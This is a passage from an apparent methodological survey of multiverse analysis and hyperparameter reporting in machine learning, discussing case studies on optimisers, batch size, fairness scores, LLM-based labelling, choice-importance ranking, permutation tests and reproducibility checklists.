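where $X$ is the set of configurations already tested and $\sigma^2(p; X)$ is the surrogate's variance at the point $p$. The integral adds up the change in variance over the whole search space $\mathcal{X}$, so the most negative value marks the most informative configuration. Once the surrogate is fitted, its variance depends only on which configurations have been run, not on how well they did. The procedure therefore has no preference for configurations with high scores, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimisation deliberately seeks them out.

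Bell and colleagues show the difference between optimisation and exploration using a support vector machine that classifies tissue samples as benign or malignant. This classifier has two main hyperparameters: $C$ sets the penalty for errors on the training data, and $\gamma$ sets how far the influence of each training example reaches. Starting from the same initial sample, they chose 23 more configurations with each approach. Optimisation suggested a single good region. Exploration showed that this region was part of a long plateau, on which almost any $C$ works if $\gamma$ changes with it. The best accuracy was similar either way, so optimisation was enough to find a good classifier, but it would have been wrong to claim that the task requires a particular $C$.

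### SGD minus Adam

In their first case study, they returned to the dispute over SGD and Adam. The evaluation function was the test accuracy of momentum SGD minus that of Adam, for a VGG network on CIFAR-10. The search space covered learning rates from 0.0001 to 1 and Adam's ε from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-4}$. They tested 96 points and left the other optimiser settings at their defaults.

SGD outperformed Adam over a broad middle range of learning rates, starting at about 0.001. Adam did better at lower rates and at the very highest, where the surrogate's predictions were less certain. The learning rate had a main effect of 99%, and ε had practically none. Bell and colleagues conclude that the learning rate determines which optimiser looks better, and that the choice of optimiser may matter little once the learning rate is suitable.

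The learning rate dominates largely because both optimisers used the same learning rate at every point. Where SGD won, it may have won only because the shared rate suited it better than Adam, the same problem as with LoRA and PiSSA. The map therefore cannot show which optimiser would win if each were tuned separately.

The result for ε is also limited because Bell and colleagues tried values only up to $10^{-4}$, which are usually too small to change Adam's behaviour much. It does not contradict Choi and colleagues or Cooper and colleagues, who had closed the gap on this task with ε at a million or more. Extending the range of ε alone would not have settled the matter, because the learning rate has to rise with ε, and Bell and colleagues tried no learning rate above 1.

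### Batch size and learning rate in 224 trials

Training with large batches is easier to divide among many processors, but many researchers have reported that it produces models that do worse on new data, a difference known as the generalisation gap. Others have found that raising the learning rate along with the batch size closes the gap. Bell and colleagues explored the question with learning rates from 0.0001 to about 0.3, ten batch sizes from 16 to 8,192, three network designs and three image datasets. They used test accuracy as the evaluation function.

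On two of the datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all three networks had a range of settings over which accuracy held steady as long as the learning rate and batch size increased together. Bell and colleagues therefore dispute the claim that large batches do worse once the learning rate is taken into account.

Only 78 of the 224 runs provide useful evidence, or about 13 for each pairing of network and remaining dataset. Nine runs failed to converge, and the researchers dropped another 115 that did not reach 99% accuracy on the training data. Of the remaining 100, 22 used the third dataset, Tiny ImageNet, and none of those scored above 1% on test images. Bell and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%, so a fault in the data handling seems at least as likely. Excluding undertrained models makes sense in a study of trained models' performance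 on new data. But the 99% threshold removed more than half of the runs, and a multiverse analysis could have varied the threshold too.

To test whether the two settings interact, Bell and colleagues compared a surrogate that allows an interaction with one that does not. The Bayes factor is the probability of the observed results under the model without an interaction, divided by their probability under the model with one. It came out at 0.58, which they read as indicating an interaction. But it means only that the results were 1.7 times as probable with an interaction. Someone who began with even odds would end up 63% confident. Without Tiny ImageNet the factor was 0.34, which would raise that to 75%. Their own stopping rule was to continue until the Bayes factor was conclusive, and neither value is. (In the study of SGD and Adam, it was 2,635 against an interaction.)

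They also trained only one model per configuration. The surrogate can smooth out some seed noise by pooling neighbouring points, but they modelled the noise as equally large everywhere. Bell and colleagues suggest modelling the noise separately in future, so that the procedure could choose between repeating a configuration and trying a new one. Their experiments took 1,138 GPU hours in total and cost about $775, so many laboratories could have afforded further runs.

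### One model and 28 fairness scores

A multiverse can also include choices about data and evaluation, which matter a great deal when the claim is that a model treats groups equally. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, used US census data on people with low incomes to predict who has public health insurance. They measured fairness with the equalised odds difference, which is the largest gap between any two racial groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. Here, the true positive rate is the share of people with public insurance whom the model classifies as having it, and the false positive rate is the share of people without public insurance whom the model wrongly classifies as having it. A score of 0 means equal treatment by this standard, and 1 is the worst possible value.

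"One Model, Many Scores" varied nine design choices in models that predict public health insurance coverage, including which features to use, how to group ages and incomes, which of four kinds of model to train and where to set the cut-off for a positive prediction. This gave 61,440 universes, whose fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. A model can get a perfect fairness score by giving everyone the same prediction, and some of these models failed to identify a single insured person correctly. But most of the universes had similar predictive performance and still differed widely in fairness.

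Unexpectedly, the most important choice was how to split people into training and test sets, which explained 37.5% of the variance in fairness. Its interaction with the cut-off explained another 31.3%. The split was either purely random or kept the proportions of insured people, of racial groups, or of both the same in the two sets.

This result may be partly due to chance. The metric takes the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training data, so a handful of people in the test set could determine the score. Each way of splitting the data also puts different people in the test set. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five seeds and found similar importances each time. That rules out one unusual split as the explanation, but the importance would also stay high if each seed produced a new set of splits that happened to score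 well or badly. Checking whether the same option came out fairest under every seed would be a better test.

Simson and colleagues then varied only how each model was evaluated. They compared either all racial groups separately or the largest group with everyone else, included or excluded small groups, and used either the full test set or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents. These choices gave 28 evaluations per model. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst fairness scores differed by at least 0.9. One typical model scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. Some of the options are hard to defend, and they strongly discourage leaving out small groups, so the range shows what a determined person could report rather than how much honest evaluators would disagree.

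Re-evaluating a trained model takes very little compute, so almost anyone can do this part of the analysis. Sampling can reduce the compute needed for the larger part. When Simson and colleagues used a random 1% of the universes (about 614), the importances had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The ranking was much less accurate (0.53), because most choices had too little influence for a small sample to put them in order.

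### Six matches in 3,072 universes

*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (Cassee and Feldt, 2025) uses a multiverse analysis to test a claim about continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests every change to a program. An earlier study of 685 open-source projects, which one of the two researchers also worked on, found that code reviews involved less discussion after projects adopted continuous integration, while the number of changes made during a review stayed the same.

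The original study fitted separate trends to the months before and after adoption. Cassee and Feldt varied nine analytical choices, such as the length of each time period, how many days around the adoption date to leave out, and whether to average by mean or median. Only 6 of the 3,072 universes matched the original results. The rest were split roughly equally among universes that failed to confirm at least one finding, universes that produced at least one opposite finding, and universes in which at least one model could not be fitted.

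The figure of 0.2% depends on a strict definition of a match. The study had four outcomes with three coefficients each, and a universe matched only if all twelve coefficients agreed with the original in sign and significance. For each of the two measures of discussion alone, about 20% of universes matched and few gave opposite results. "Opposite" also included cases where the original found no significant effect and the new analysis did.

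All six matching universes used 45-day periods, but the original study used 30-day periods. A universe that repeated the original choices should have matched, so its absence from the six suggests that the new analysis differed from the original in some way besides the nine choices. That difference could have lowered the number of matches across the whole analysis.

Comparisons within the multiverse do not depend on agreement with the original. Changing only the period length changed the overall outcome in 86.3% of cases. Changing the number of digits the data were rounded to, which researchers rarely think of as a choice, changed the outcome in 2% of cases.

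### Language models that label data

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example as left-wing or right-wing, and then run a statistical test on the labels. The choice of model and prompt can therefore affect a conclusion about people or politics. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The study used 18 models, with five to seven prompts per task, to label texts for 37 tasks from published datasets. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

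They report two quantities. Risk is the probability that a randomly chosen configuration leads to the wrong conclusion. It averages the error rate for hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference with the error rate for those where they do:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{false positives} + \text{missed effects} + \text{reversed effects}}{2}.$$

GPT-4o, the best model, had a risk of (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2, or about 31%. The smallest models, with a billion parameters, had a risk of 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels.

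Feasibility is the share of hypotheses for which at least one configuration gives a particular wrong answer. A researcher could have found a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, hidden 98.1% of the real differences and reversed the direction of 68.3% of them. These shares partly reflect the number of attempts, since each task had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt. With only the seven best models, the shares for false positives and hidden differences fell to 69.7% and 68.1%, which is still high for choices that reviewers would accept.

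Some of these errors are minor. If human labels give p = .06 and a model's labels give p = .04, the conclusion counts as a false positive, although the two results are nearly the same. False positives were most common, at close to 70%, where the human labels had only just missed significance. But errors remained frequent far from the threshold, even when the labels were accurate. On one task, some configurations scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy and still had a 50% risk of error. This can happen when a model makes few mistakes but most of them fall on one of the groups being compared.

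Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. This is consistent with their finding that a few reworded prompts can produce almost any result, because their regression included only whether a prompt was detailed and whether it contained examples, not its exact wording. These features can make little difference on average even if particular wordings reverse particular conclusions. The regression also explained just 15% of the total variation.

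A multiverse analysis of a single finding can be more reassuring. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study which found that politicians from left-leaning German parties more often express warmth and concern for others. They combined several language models and older classifiers with different training data, samples and statistical tests, producing 960 universes. The direction of the effect mostly held, although many intervals included zero when the sample was small and balanced by party.

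They also reported runs that failed, which published papers usually leave out. In every universe, one language model, Teuken, gave no usable label for more than half of the texts. The missing labels were spread unevenly across the parties, so dropping those texts could have biased the result. Support vector machines labelled every text and did about as well as several newer methods.

In another of their re-analyses, the multiverse supported one of a paper's claims much more consistently than another. The paper had reported that helpful children have more friends in class, and that children tend to befriend others who are about as helpful as they are. The first effect was significant in 319 of 324 universes, but the second in only 47. Many of the other universes lacked the data to test the second claim rather than contradicting it, because the statistical model converged for as few as 3 of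 the 34 classrooms.

### Prompts in model evaluation

How much the prompt matters depends on what an evaluation compares. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 prompts on six models and measured how closely the scores the models assigned agreed with a reference standard. Agreement usually depended more on the model than on the prompt. But three of the models agreed with the standard much better under some groups of prompts than others, so results from a single prompt could have misrepresented them.

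Prompts matter more when the methods being compared are closely related, like the text-generation methods in *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models*, whose ranking varied with the prompt template. Across templates, however, methods that produce several tokens at once consistently did worse than producing one at a time. A multiverse analysis can therefore support a firm conclusion even when other parts of the ranking change.

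A large spread may also come from including an invalid universe. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that scored 75.8% or 21.1% on the same multiple-choice questions, depending on the prompt format and the method of reading off its answers. The lower score, close to guessing, came from reading the answer from the wrong place. Including that method in a multiverse would have made the model's knowledge look far more uncertain than it was.

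### Ranking the choices

After running a multiverse, researchers usually want to know which choices caused the differences. Many fit a regression or another predictive model to the results and treat its coefficients as measures of importance. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, argue that this step is unnecessary if every universe has already been run. Their method, DECIDE, compares universes that differ in only one choice:

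$$\text{total}(i) = \Lambda_b\left(\Phi\left(\{f(j, b)\}_j\right)\right).$$

Here $b$ is one combination of all the other choices, $j$ runs through the options for choice $i$, and $f$ is the result. $\Phi$ measures the spread among those options, and $\Lambda$ summarises the spreads over all values of $b$. If $\Phi$ is the variance and $\Lambda$ is the mean, dividing the mean variance by the total variance gives the total effect from the previous section. Taking the mean over $b$ first and then the variance over $j$ gives the main effect, after the same division.

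In the team's specification curve, switching from the last training step to the best one always changes the difference by 2 points. Two values 2 points apart have a variance of 1, so the stopping point has an importance of 1. The dataset changes the difference by 0.6 points, which gives it an importance of 0.09, and the batch size changes it by 0.2 points, which gives it an importance of 0.01. The stopping point therefore accounts for 91% of the total importance, the dataset for 8% and the batch size for 1%.

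Rewolinski and colleagues show how a fitted model can misrank choices by importance. They constructed eight universes from three choices. Changing either of the first two always moved accuracy by 5 points, up or down depending on the other. Changing the third always moved it by 4 points. A linear regression gave the first two choices no importance, and measures based on random forests, which average many decision trees, also ranked the third choice first. DECIDE correctly ranked the first two choices above the third.

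But eight universes are very few for a random forest, and DECIDE's advantage over it was small on real data. Rewolinski and colleagues removed one choice at a time from the 2016 fertility multiverse and compared the rankings of the remaining choices before and after. The average rank correlation was 0.91 for DECIDE's total effects, 0.88 for total effects from a random forest and 0.65 for regression. On a multiverse of 1,728 analyses of whether hurricanes with female names are deadlier, the correlations were 0.86, 0.85 and 0.69. Counting interactions evidently matters more than avoiding a fitted model. In the hurricane data, the choice of whether to log-transform damage had the third-largest total effect but almost no main effect, so a regression without interactions would have missed it.

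DECIDE can also rank choices by their worst-case effect, using the range as $\Phi$ and the maximum as $\Lambda$. In a simulated multiverse of 4,096 universes, one choice lowered accuracy by 30 points, but only when six other choices each had a particular setting. That choice ranked last of twelve by average importance but first by worst-case effect.

The method needs the result of every universe, so it cannot replace the surrogate in a study like Bell and colleagues', where the learning rate varies continuously. It also treats each result as exact. If seed noise gave the difference in each of the team's eight universes a standard error of 0.5 points, it would add about 0.125 to the estimated importance of every choice. That is more than the true importance of the dataset or the batch size, so the team could identify the stopping point as the main cause but could not reliably rank the other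 two.

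## Which configurations count as valid alternatives

Every universe in a multiverse analysis is supposed to be a reasonable version of the same study. Some options clearly fail that standard, such as reading a language model's answers from the wrong place. More often, all the options are in common use, and it is hard to tell whether they are alternatives to one another.

### Defensible options that are not equivalent

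*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, distinguishes defensible analyses from equivalent ones. An analysis is defensible if it could pass peer review as the only analysis in a paper. Two analyses are equivalent if researchers have good reason to treat them as interchangeable for the purpose at hand. For example, psychologists score some tests by the proportion of correct answers and others by d′, which corrects for a bias towards one answer. Both scores are standard, but they measure different things, so a finding that holds for only one is not necessarily fragile.

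Similarly, the GPT-3 learning rate that several papers used for AdamW was defensible by the usual standard, but not equivalent to the better rate that Wen and colleagues found.

Which configurations are valid depends on the aim of the analysis. A study of why published results disagree should include whatever configurations researchers actually use, even the GPT-3 learning rate, but a test of whether a new optimiser is better should leave that rate out, because including it would count a known mistake as evidence.

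Short and colleagues build on a classification that the psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad proposed in 2021. It sorts options by a criterion that the researcher states, such as measuring the same construct, testing the same effect or estimating it with similar precision:

- Type E (equivalent): researchers expect the options to do equally well on the criterion, so all of them belong in the multiverse.
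- Type N (non-equivalent): the options differ on the criterion, and researchers should exclude the less justifiable ones.
- Type U (uncertain): nobody knows whether the options are equivalent. Researchers may include them, especially in exploratory work.

### Learning rates, weight decays and Adam's ε

A learning rate at which training diverges is Type N for a claim about accuracy. The resulting model guesses at random, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well the method works when training succeeds. But the team has to judge whole configurations, because a learning rate of 0.01 may work with a batch size of 256 and diverge with 32. Short and colleagues make the same point about statistics, where a strict rule for removing outliers may be fine in general but not in a small sample with a complicated model.

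The team should also decide how to handle failed runs before it sees the results. If only the new method diverges at a learning rate of 0.01, dropping those runs hides a weakness that users would want to know about. Reporting the number of dropped runs for each method would reveal it.

Two common weight decays, say 0.0001 and 0.0005, are normally Type E. The team has no prior reason to prefer either, and a claim that holds for only one of them is weaker than it looks. But options that are equivalent when evaluating one method can stop being equivalent when comparing several. Lion and AdamW work best with very different weight decays, so a multiverse that gave both optimisers the same value would favour one of them in almost every universe.

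Adam's ε is harder to classify, because a large enough value makes Adam behave like momentum SGD. A huge ε is a legitimate setting for testing whether Adam does worse than SGD even with all its settings tuned. It is not legitimate for testing whether giving each parameter its own step size does harm, because it removes those separate step sizes and the comparison becomes SGD against SGD. Adam also turns into SGD gradually as ε grows, so there is no obvious cutoff. Some critics of the three types would prefer a continuous scale of equivalence for this sort of reason.

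Social scientists have a similar dispute about control variables. Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that analyses with different control variables often estimate different quantities, so they do not belong in one multiverse. Short and colleagues suggest running a separate multiverse for each quantity. For Adam, that would mean one analysis with ε restricted to small values and another with ε unrestricted, with a separate claim for each.

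Researchers can also use the data to test whether options are equivalent, for example by accepting those whose results fall within a set distance of each other. This is risky if the claim is about those same results. A team comparing two methods is guaranteed to find a stable difference between them if it keeps only configurations that give similar differences. It is safer to use a criterion such as whether both methods' training loss has levelled off.

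For a claim about tuned methods, each universe should be a whole search, and the searches can differ in their ranges, budgets, seeds or data splits. The 60 configurations within the team's search are not equivalent ways of measuring what a tuned method can do, because the team knows after the search that most of them are worse than the best one. Single configurations are the right universes if the claim is that the new method helps at whatever settings a user happens to have.

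### Is the search space just another choice?

Somebody still has to choose the search space in a multiverse analysis, an obvious objection that Bell and colleagues anticipated. They consider it more principled to choose dimensions and bounds than specific points. They also point out that declaring each dimension makes the researcher's assumptions about relevance explicit, so later researchers can criticise the choice and add to it.

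Bell and colleagues' reply about openness is convincing, and their own study of SGD and Adam illustrates it. Because they stated their range for ε, anyone can see that it left out the very large values with which other researchers had closed the gap. A paper that reported only one value of ε would have given readers less to criticise. Bell and colleagues also name dimensions they would like to see added, including other network designs, datasets and software frameworks.

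But a choice can still determine the answer when it is disclosed. Within those bounds, ε had practically no effect, largely because of where the bounds were set. A range may even mislead readers more than a single setting does, because they may draw a general conclusion such as "ε hardly matters", whereas they can see that a single setting is only one case. Researchers can also declare only the dimensions they think of. Sophia's apparent advantage over AdamW depended partly on incomplete shuffling of the training data, which few people would have listed as a dimension.

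A researcher can also try several search spaces and publish the most favourable one. Short and colleagues therefore recommend preregistering a multiverse, which means recording the options, the reasons for them and the planned analysis before running anything. Bell and colleagues also favour preregistration. It prevents researchers from choosing a search space after seeing the results, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen range.

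Other people can supply the options instead. Short and colleagues describe literature reviews, expert panels and projects in which independent teams each contribute their preferred analysis. Rewolinski and colleagues cite a large example from 2026, in which Aczel and colleagues had at least five analysts re-analyse each of 100 published findings in social science. Only 34% of the re-analyses closely matched the original result. Analysts who have no stake in a result are less likely to choose options that favour it, but they may share the habits of their field, so if every team had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3, a panel would have endorsed those settings.

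### Why a share of universes is not a probability

Suppose method A beats method B at the three highest of the team's five learning rates, whatever the batch size and weight decay. A wins in 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 of the 60 configurations, or 60%. Adding learning rates can change this share even though the methods stay the same. If the team adds two lower rates and A loses at both, A wins in 36 of 84 configurations, or 43%. If the team instead adds two rates between 0.001 and 0.01 and A wins at both, the share is 60 of 84, or 71%.

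Random search does not remove the problem, because the team still has to choose a distribution. Suppose A wins at every learning rate above 0.0006 and loses at every rate below it. If the team draws rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 evenly on a logarithmic scale, A wins about 61% of the time. If it draws them evenly on a linear scale, A wins about 95% of the time.

Short and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Within one universe, a confidence interval describes how much the result might vary with a new sample, which is a matter of probability. Across universes, the results only show what is possible under different reasonable choices. A result that appears in more universes is not more likely to be correct, because the universes are not a random sample.

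Researchers can turn the share into a probability by weighting the options, which Rewolinski and colleagues' method allows. If surveys showed that 85% of users train at learning rates where A wins, and the other settings made no difference, a randomly chosen user would have an 85% chance of being better off with A. That number is useful, but it describes users' habits as much as the methods, and it is not the probability that A is the better method.

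The number of universes does not measure the strength of the evidence either. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* found that every ε from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-6}$ gave similar results in language-model training. If the same held for the team, adding those ten powers of ten to its grid would turn 36 wins out of 60 into 360 out of 600. A test that treated the universes as independent would then give a p-value of about one in a million instead of roughly 0.15, although the team would have learned almost nothing new. Short and colleagues recommend measuring how similar the universes are, so that readers do not mistake agreement among near-duplicates for robustness.

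The statement that A wins at learning rates of 0.001 and above and loses at 0.0003 and below has none of these problems, and it stays true whichever rates the team adds.

### Testing a whole multiverse at once

Some statistical tests do allow for the overlap between universes. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson designed one for the specification curve. In a simple experiment with two groups, it works as follows:

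1. Choose a summary of the whole curve, such as the median effect or the share of significant results.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the participants, which removes any real effect.
3. Run every specification on the shuffled data and compute the same summary.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled data give a summary at least as extreme as the real one.

Running every specification on each shuffled data set keeps the results correlated across specifications as they are in the real data. A significant result means that the observed curve would be surprising if the effect were zero in every specification, but it does not show that the effect exists in all of them.

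Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, treat the choices as a multiple-testing problem instead. Their method lets researchers try $m$ analyses and report the smallest p-value, provided that they correct it. The corrected value is

$$\tilde p = P\left(\min_{1 \le \ell \le m} P_\ell \le p_{(1)} \;\middle|\; \text{no effect in any analysis}\right),$$

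where $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest p-value observed and $P_\ell$ is the p-value that analysis $\ell$ would give on other data. Shuffling supplies the estimate here too. Mandl and colleagues illustrate the idea with a study which reported that women who ate breakfast cereal before pregnancy had more sons (p = .0034). The study had tested many other foods as well. When critics shuffled the babies' sexes, the smallest p-value was at least that low about 28% of the time, so the corrected value is 0.28.

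Mandl and colleagues applied the method to hospital records of 3,163 operations, with 48 ways of testing whether blood oxygen during brain surgery is related to later complications. They replaced the real complications with random ones, so no relationship existed. At least one of the 48 analyses was still significant in about 70% of simulated data sets with 100 patients and 76% of those with 3,000. About 28 independent tests would give a rate of 76%, whereas 48 would give 91%. With the correction, the rate stayed at 5%. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by 48, was stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between analyses.

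Poor options affect the two tests differently. Mandl and colleagues imagine 99 unsuitable analyses that cannot detect a real effect and one good analysis that can. The median effect is then zero, so the specification-curve test does not detect the effect, but the smallest p-value probably remains significant after correction. They see this as an advantage of their method. However, a significant corrected p-value shows only that there is an effect in at least one analysis. To claim robustness, researchers need to reject the hypothesis that the effect is absent in at least one analysis. Short and colleagues cite a recent framework that can test this.

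Both methods also need a way to shuffle the data that removes only the effect. Mandl and colleagues explain why this can be difficult. Shuffling group labels makes the groups' variances equal as well as their averages, and the hypothesis may not require equal variances. If the analysis controls for other variables, shuffling the exposure (such as blood oxygen) also breaks its relationship with those variables.

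### What goes wrong with benchmarks

For two machine-learning methods, the natural equivalent of shuffling is to swap their names, which needs no retraining. Suppose the team runs methods A and B in all 60 configurations with five seeds, and each seed also sets the data split. A split that happens to suit A may suit it in every configuration, so for each seed the team must swap the names in all 60 configurations together. Five seeds allow only $2^5 = 32$ patterns of swaps, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Even if A won every run, the result would not be significant at the 5% level. Swapping names separately in each configuration would give much smaller p-values, but only by wrongly treating results from the same split as independent.

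A larger difficulty is the hypothesis being tested, that the effect is zero in every specification. This is often plausible in psychology, but two different training methods almost never perform identically at every setting, so a test with enough seeds will reject the hypothesis whether or not either method is better. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, LoRA and PiSSA had practically the same accuracy when each used its own best learning rate. Over the four learning rates shown earlier, the median difference is 0.9 points in PiSSA's favour, but without the lowest rate it is 1.4 points in LoRA's favour. With enough seeds, both medians could be highly significant.

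The correction for the smallest p-value has a different mismatch with machine learning, where researchers usually select the highest score and may not compute a p-value at all. They can already address that kind of selection with a fresh test set. Mandl and colleagues discuss a similar approach, choosing an analysis on one part of the data and confirming it on the rest. Splitting the data and correcting the p-value both make real effects harder to detect, and Mandl and colleagues leave open which does so more.

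### Do the results of a multiverse replicate?

Even a well-chosen multiverse normally uses one dataset. Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, instead used data from ten large replication projects in psychology, with 211 samples and 14 outcomes. Within each project, many laboratories had followed the same protocol. The researchers varied the same choices in every laboratory's data, such as which ages to include and how to define outliers. This usually gave thousands of results per study.

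The choice that mattered most differed between laboratories. In a project on whether self-control runs out with use, one laboratory's estimate depended mainly on how accurate participants had to be on the main task, and another's on the rule for outliers. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues conclude that such differences are mostly unsystematic. Samples typically had around 80 to 100 people, and excluding a few shifts the estimate by an amount that depends on who they happen to be.

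About 70% of the 294 studies (counting each outcome separately) had no significant result in the predicted direction anywhere in their multiverse. The researchers suggest, based on this, that turning a null result into a significant one may be harder than many people expect. But the other 30% had at least one such result, compared with the 2.5% expected from a single two-sided test when no effect exists, though a few of the projects may have studied real effects. The choices were also relatively mild, since none changed the statistical model or the outcome.

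In machine learning, a choice's effect may differ between datasets for real reasons. For example, a learning rate may suit speech recognition but not translation. To distinguish such differences from chance, researchers would have to repeat the multiverse analysis on the same task with new seeds and new test examples, and then on other tasks. Simson and colleagues did part of this by repeating their fairness analysis with five seeds, but Bell and colleagues did not check their maps this way.

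### What a multiverse is good for

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman titled a February 2026 paper *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, ten years after Gelman helped to introduce multiverse analysis. A few months before that paper, the sociologist Katrin Auspurg had argued that a few carefully chosen models test robustness better than billions of regressions. Short and colleagues defend large multiverses if researchers select and document the options systematically. They list three possible aims: measuring how much results vary, finding out which choices cause the variation, and drawing a conclusion about the effect itself.

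The arguments in this section matter most for the last of these aims, because any overall verdict depends on which options were included. Short and colleagues also report disagreement about whether a multiverse should identify the best analysis. They warn against choosing the one with the largest effect, since bias can also enlarge an effect. Choosing a best configuration is easier to justify in machine learning, because accuracy on new examples is a legitimate reason to prefer one, though the size of a new method's lead over its baseline is not.

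Rewolinski and colleagues suggest that importance scores could help settle the argument about size by identifying choices with so little influence that researchers can safely drop them. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a choice that hardly matters in one sample may matter most in another. Researchers should therefore drop a choice only after it has made little difference in several data sets.

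The compute required is another reason to keep the multiverse small when comparing tuned methods. If the team runs a full search for both methods in every universe, each universe takes 120 training runs. Eight universes, covering two search ranges, two datasets and two stopping rules, would take up to 960 runs, or 480 if the team records the scores for both stopping rules during the same runs.

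## What published papers disclose about their tuning

Few papers include a multiverse analysis, so readers usually have to judge a result from what its authors wrote about choosing the configuration. For *Show Your Work* in 2019, Dodge and colleagues checked how much authors disclosed. They picked 50 papers with experiments at random from EMNLP 2018, a large language-processing conference, and looked for ten pieces of information:

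| Information | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| How the data were split | 92% |
| At least some of the best hyperparameter values | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
| Computing hardware | 18% |
| Running time | 14% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Average or spread of scores | 10% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Search ranges | 8% |

None of the papers included all ten items. Most authors gave the winning settings, but very few described the search behind them. The sample is small. Four papers out of 50 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 2% to 19%, and even 19% would be low.

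The 2018 paper *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* includes a rough survey of more than ten papers on a popular reading-comprehension dataset. Most of these papers reported only the best single model's score and omitted the number of experiments. Readers therefore could not correct for selection bias, which depends on that number.

### Baselines and newer audits

Authors write even less about tuning the baselines, the methods they compare their own model with. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) examined papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Of these, 41 (73%) discussed tuning their own model, but only 14 gave the search ranges and 4 gave the best values. For the baselines, none gave the best values and 94% gave no ranges. Authors who had tuned the baselines would have known both, so the omission is some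 evidence that many had not.

In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 101 papers on defect prediction published between 2019 and 2023. Two people read each paper and resolved any disagreements. Only 19 papers linked to the analysis code. Of the 83 papers whose results could vary between repetitions or data splits, 32 reported how much they varied.

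The largest audit covers much more of machine learning but is less specific about tuning. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about seven kinds of documentation in 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among empirical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

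None of the seven questions was specifically about the number of trials or the baseline's tuning. The closest was whether the authors described the experimental setup, and the language model answered "yes" to that question too often. When people checked 160 papers, they disagreed with about a quarter of its "yes" answers. The growth in open code and data is too large to dismiss, but it does not mean that authors now describe their hyperparameter searches.

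### What silence can mean

*Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success* (2018) found no mention of tuning in 20 of 87 papers on online courses. It gives three possible explanations: the researchers used default settings, they tuned but did not report it, or their software tuned the model automatically. Only the second could be selective reporting, and even then the researchers may have thought the search too routine to describe. An audit of papers cannot distinguish these cases.

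Asking researchers directly can help. Bouthillier and Varoquaux surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, two leading machine-learning conferences. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting, and suggest a similar study in machine learning.

Full disclosure does not guarantee a representative configuration either. Wilson and colleagues described both their learning-rate grid and their use of defaults, so they would have done well in most audits, but their conclusion about Adam still depended on those choices.

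### Have checklists changed practice?

Dodge and colleagues turned their ten items into a checklist, and natural language processing conferences began to require a version of it in 2020. Authors had to state whether they had reported the search ranges, the number of trials, the selection method and the best configuration, but they did not have to report any of these.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Researchers whose papers were accepted claimed to report 8 of 10 items more often than the 2018 sample had. The later figures were self-reported, whereas the 2018 figures came from people reading the papers, and Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that the later figures are probably too high. At NeurIPS 2019, researchers claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but reviewers put the share at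 27.7%. Reporting rates barely changed between the four language-processing conferences, so any improvement stalled quickly.

Authors answered "not applicable" to every hyperparameter question in 22% of submissions. Some had trained no models, and others had taken their hyperparameters from earlier work. Borrowed hyperparameters can still determine the outcome of a comparison, as they did when researchers used GPT-3's learning rate for AdamW.

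By 2025, EMNLP's checklist had become less precise about tuning. It had a single question about the experimental setup, "including hyperparameter search and best-found hyperparameter values", and an author who gave only the winning values might reasonably answer yes. Another question was whether readers could tell if a score was a maximum, a mean or a single run. Neither question explicitly covered how many prompts the researchers had tried, although the prompt may be the main thing they tune in a study that trains no model.

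Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 3,214 completed ACL checklists. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or very short, though a short explanation may be enough. Authors explained their answers best in the section on experiments. But 15.5% of main-track checklists contradicted themselves, for example by answering "no" to a general question and then "yes" to a question that depended on it.

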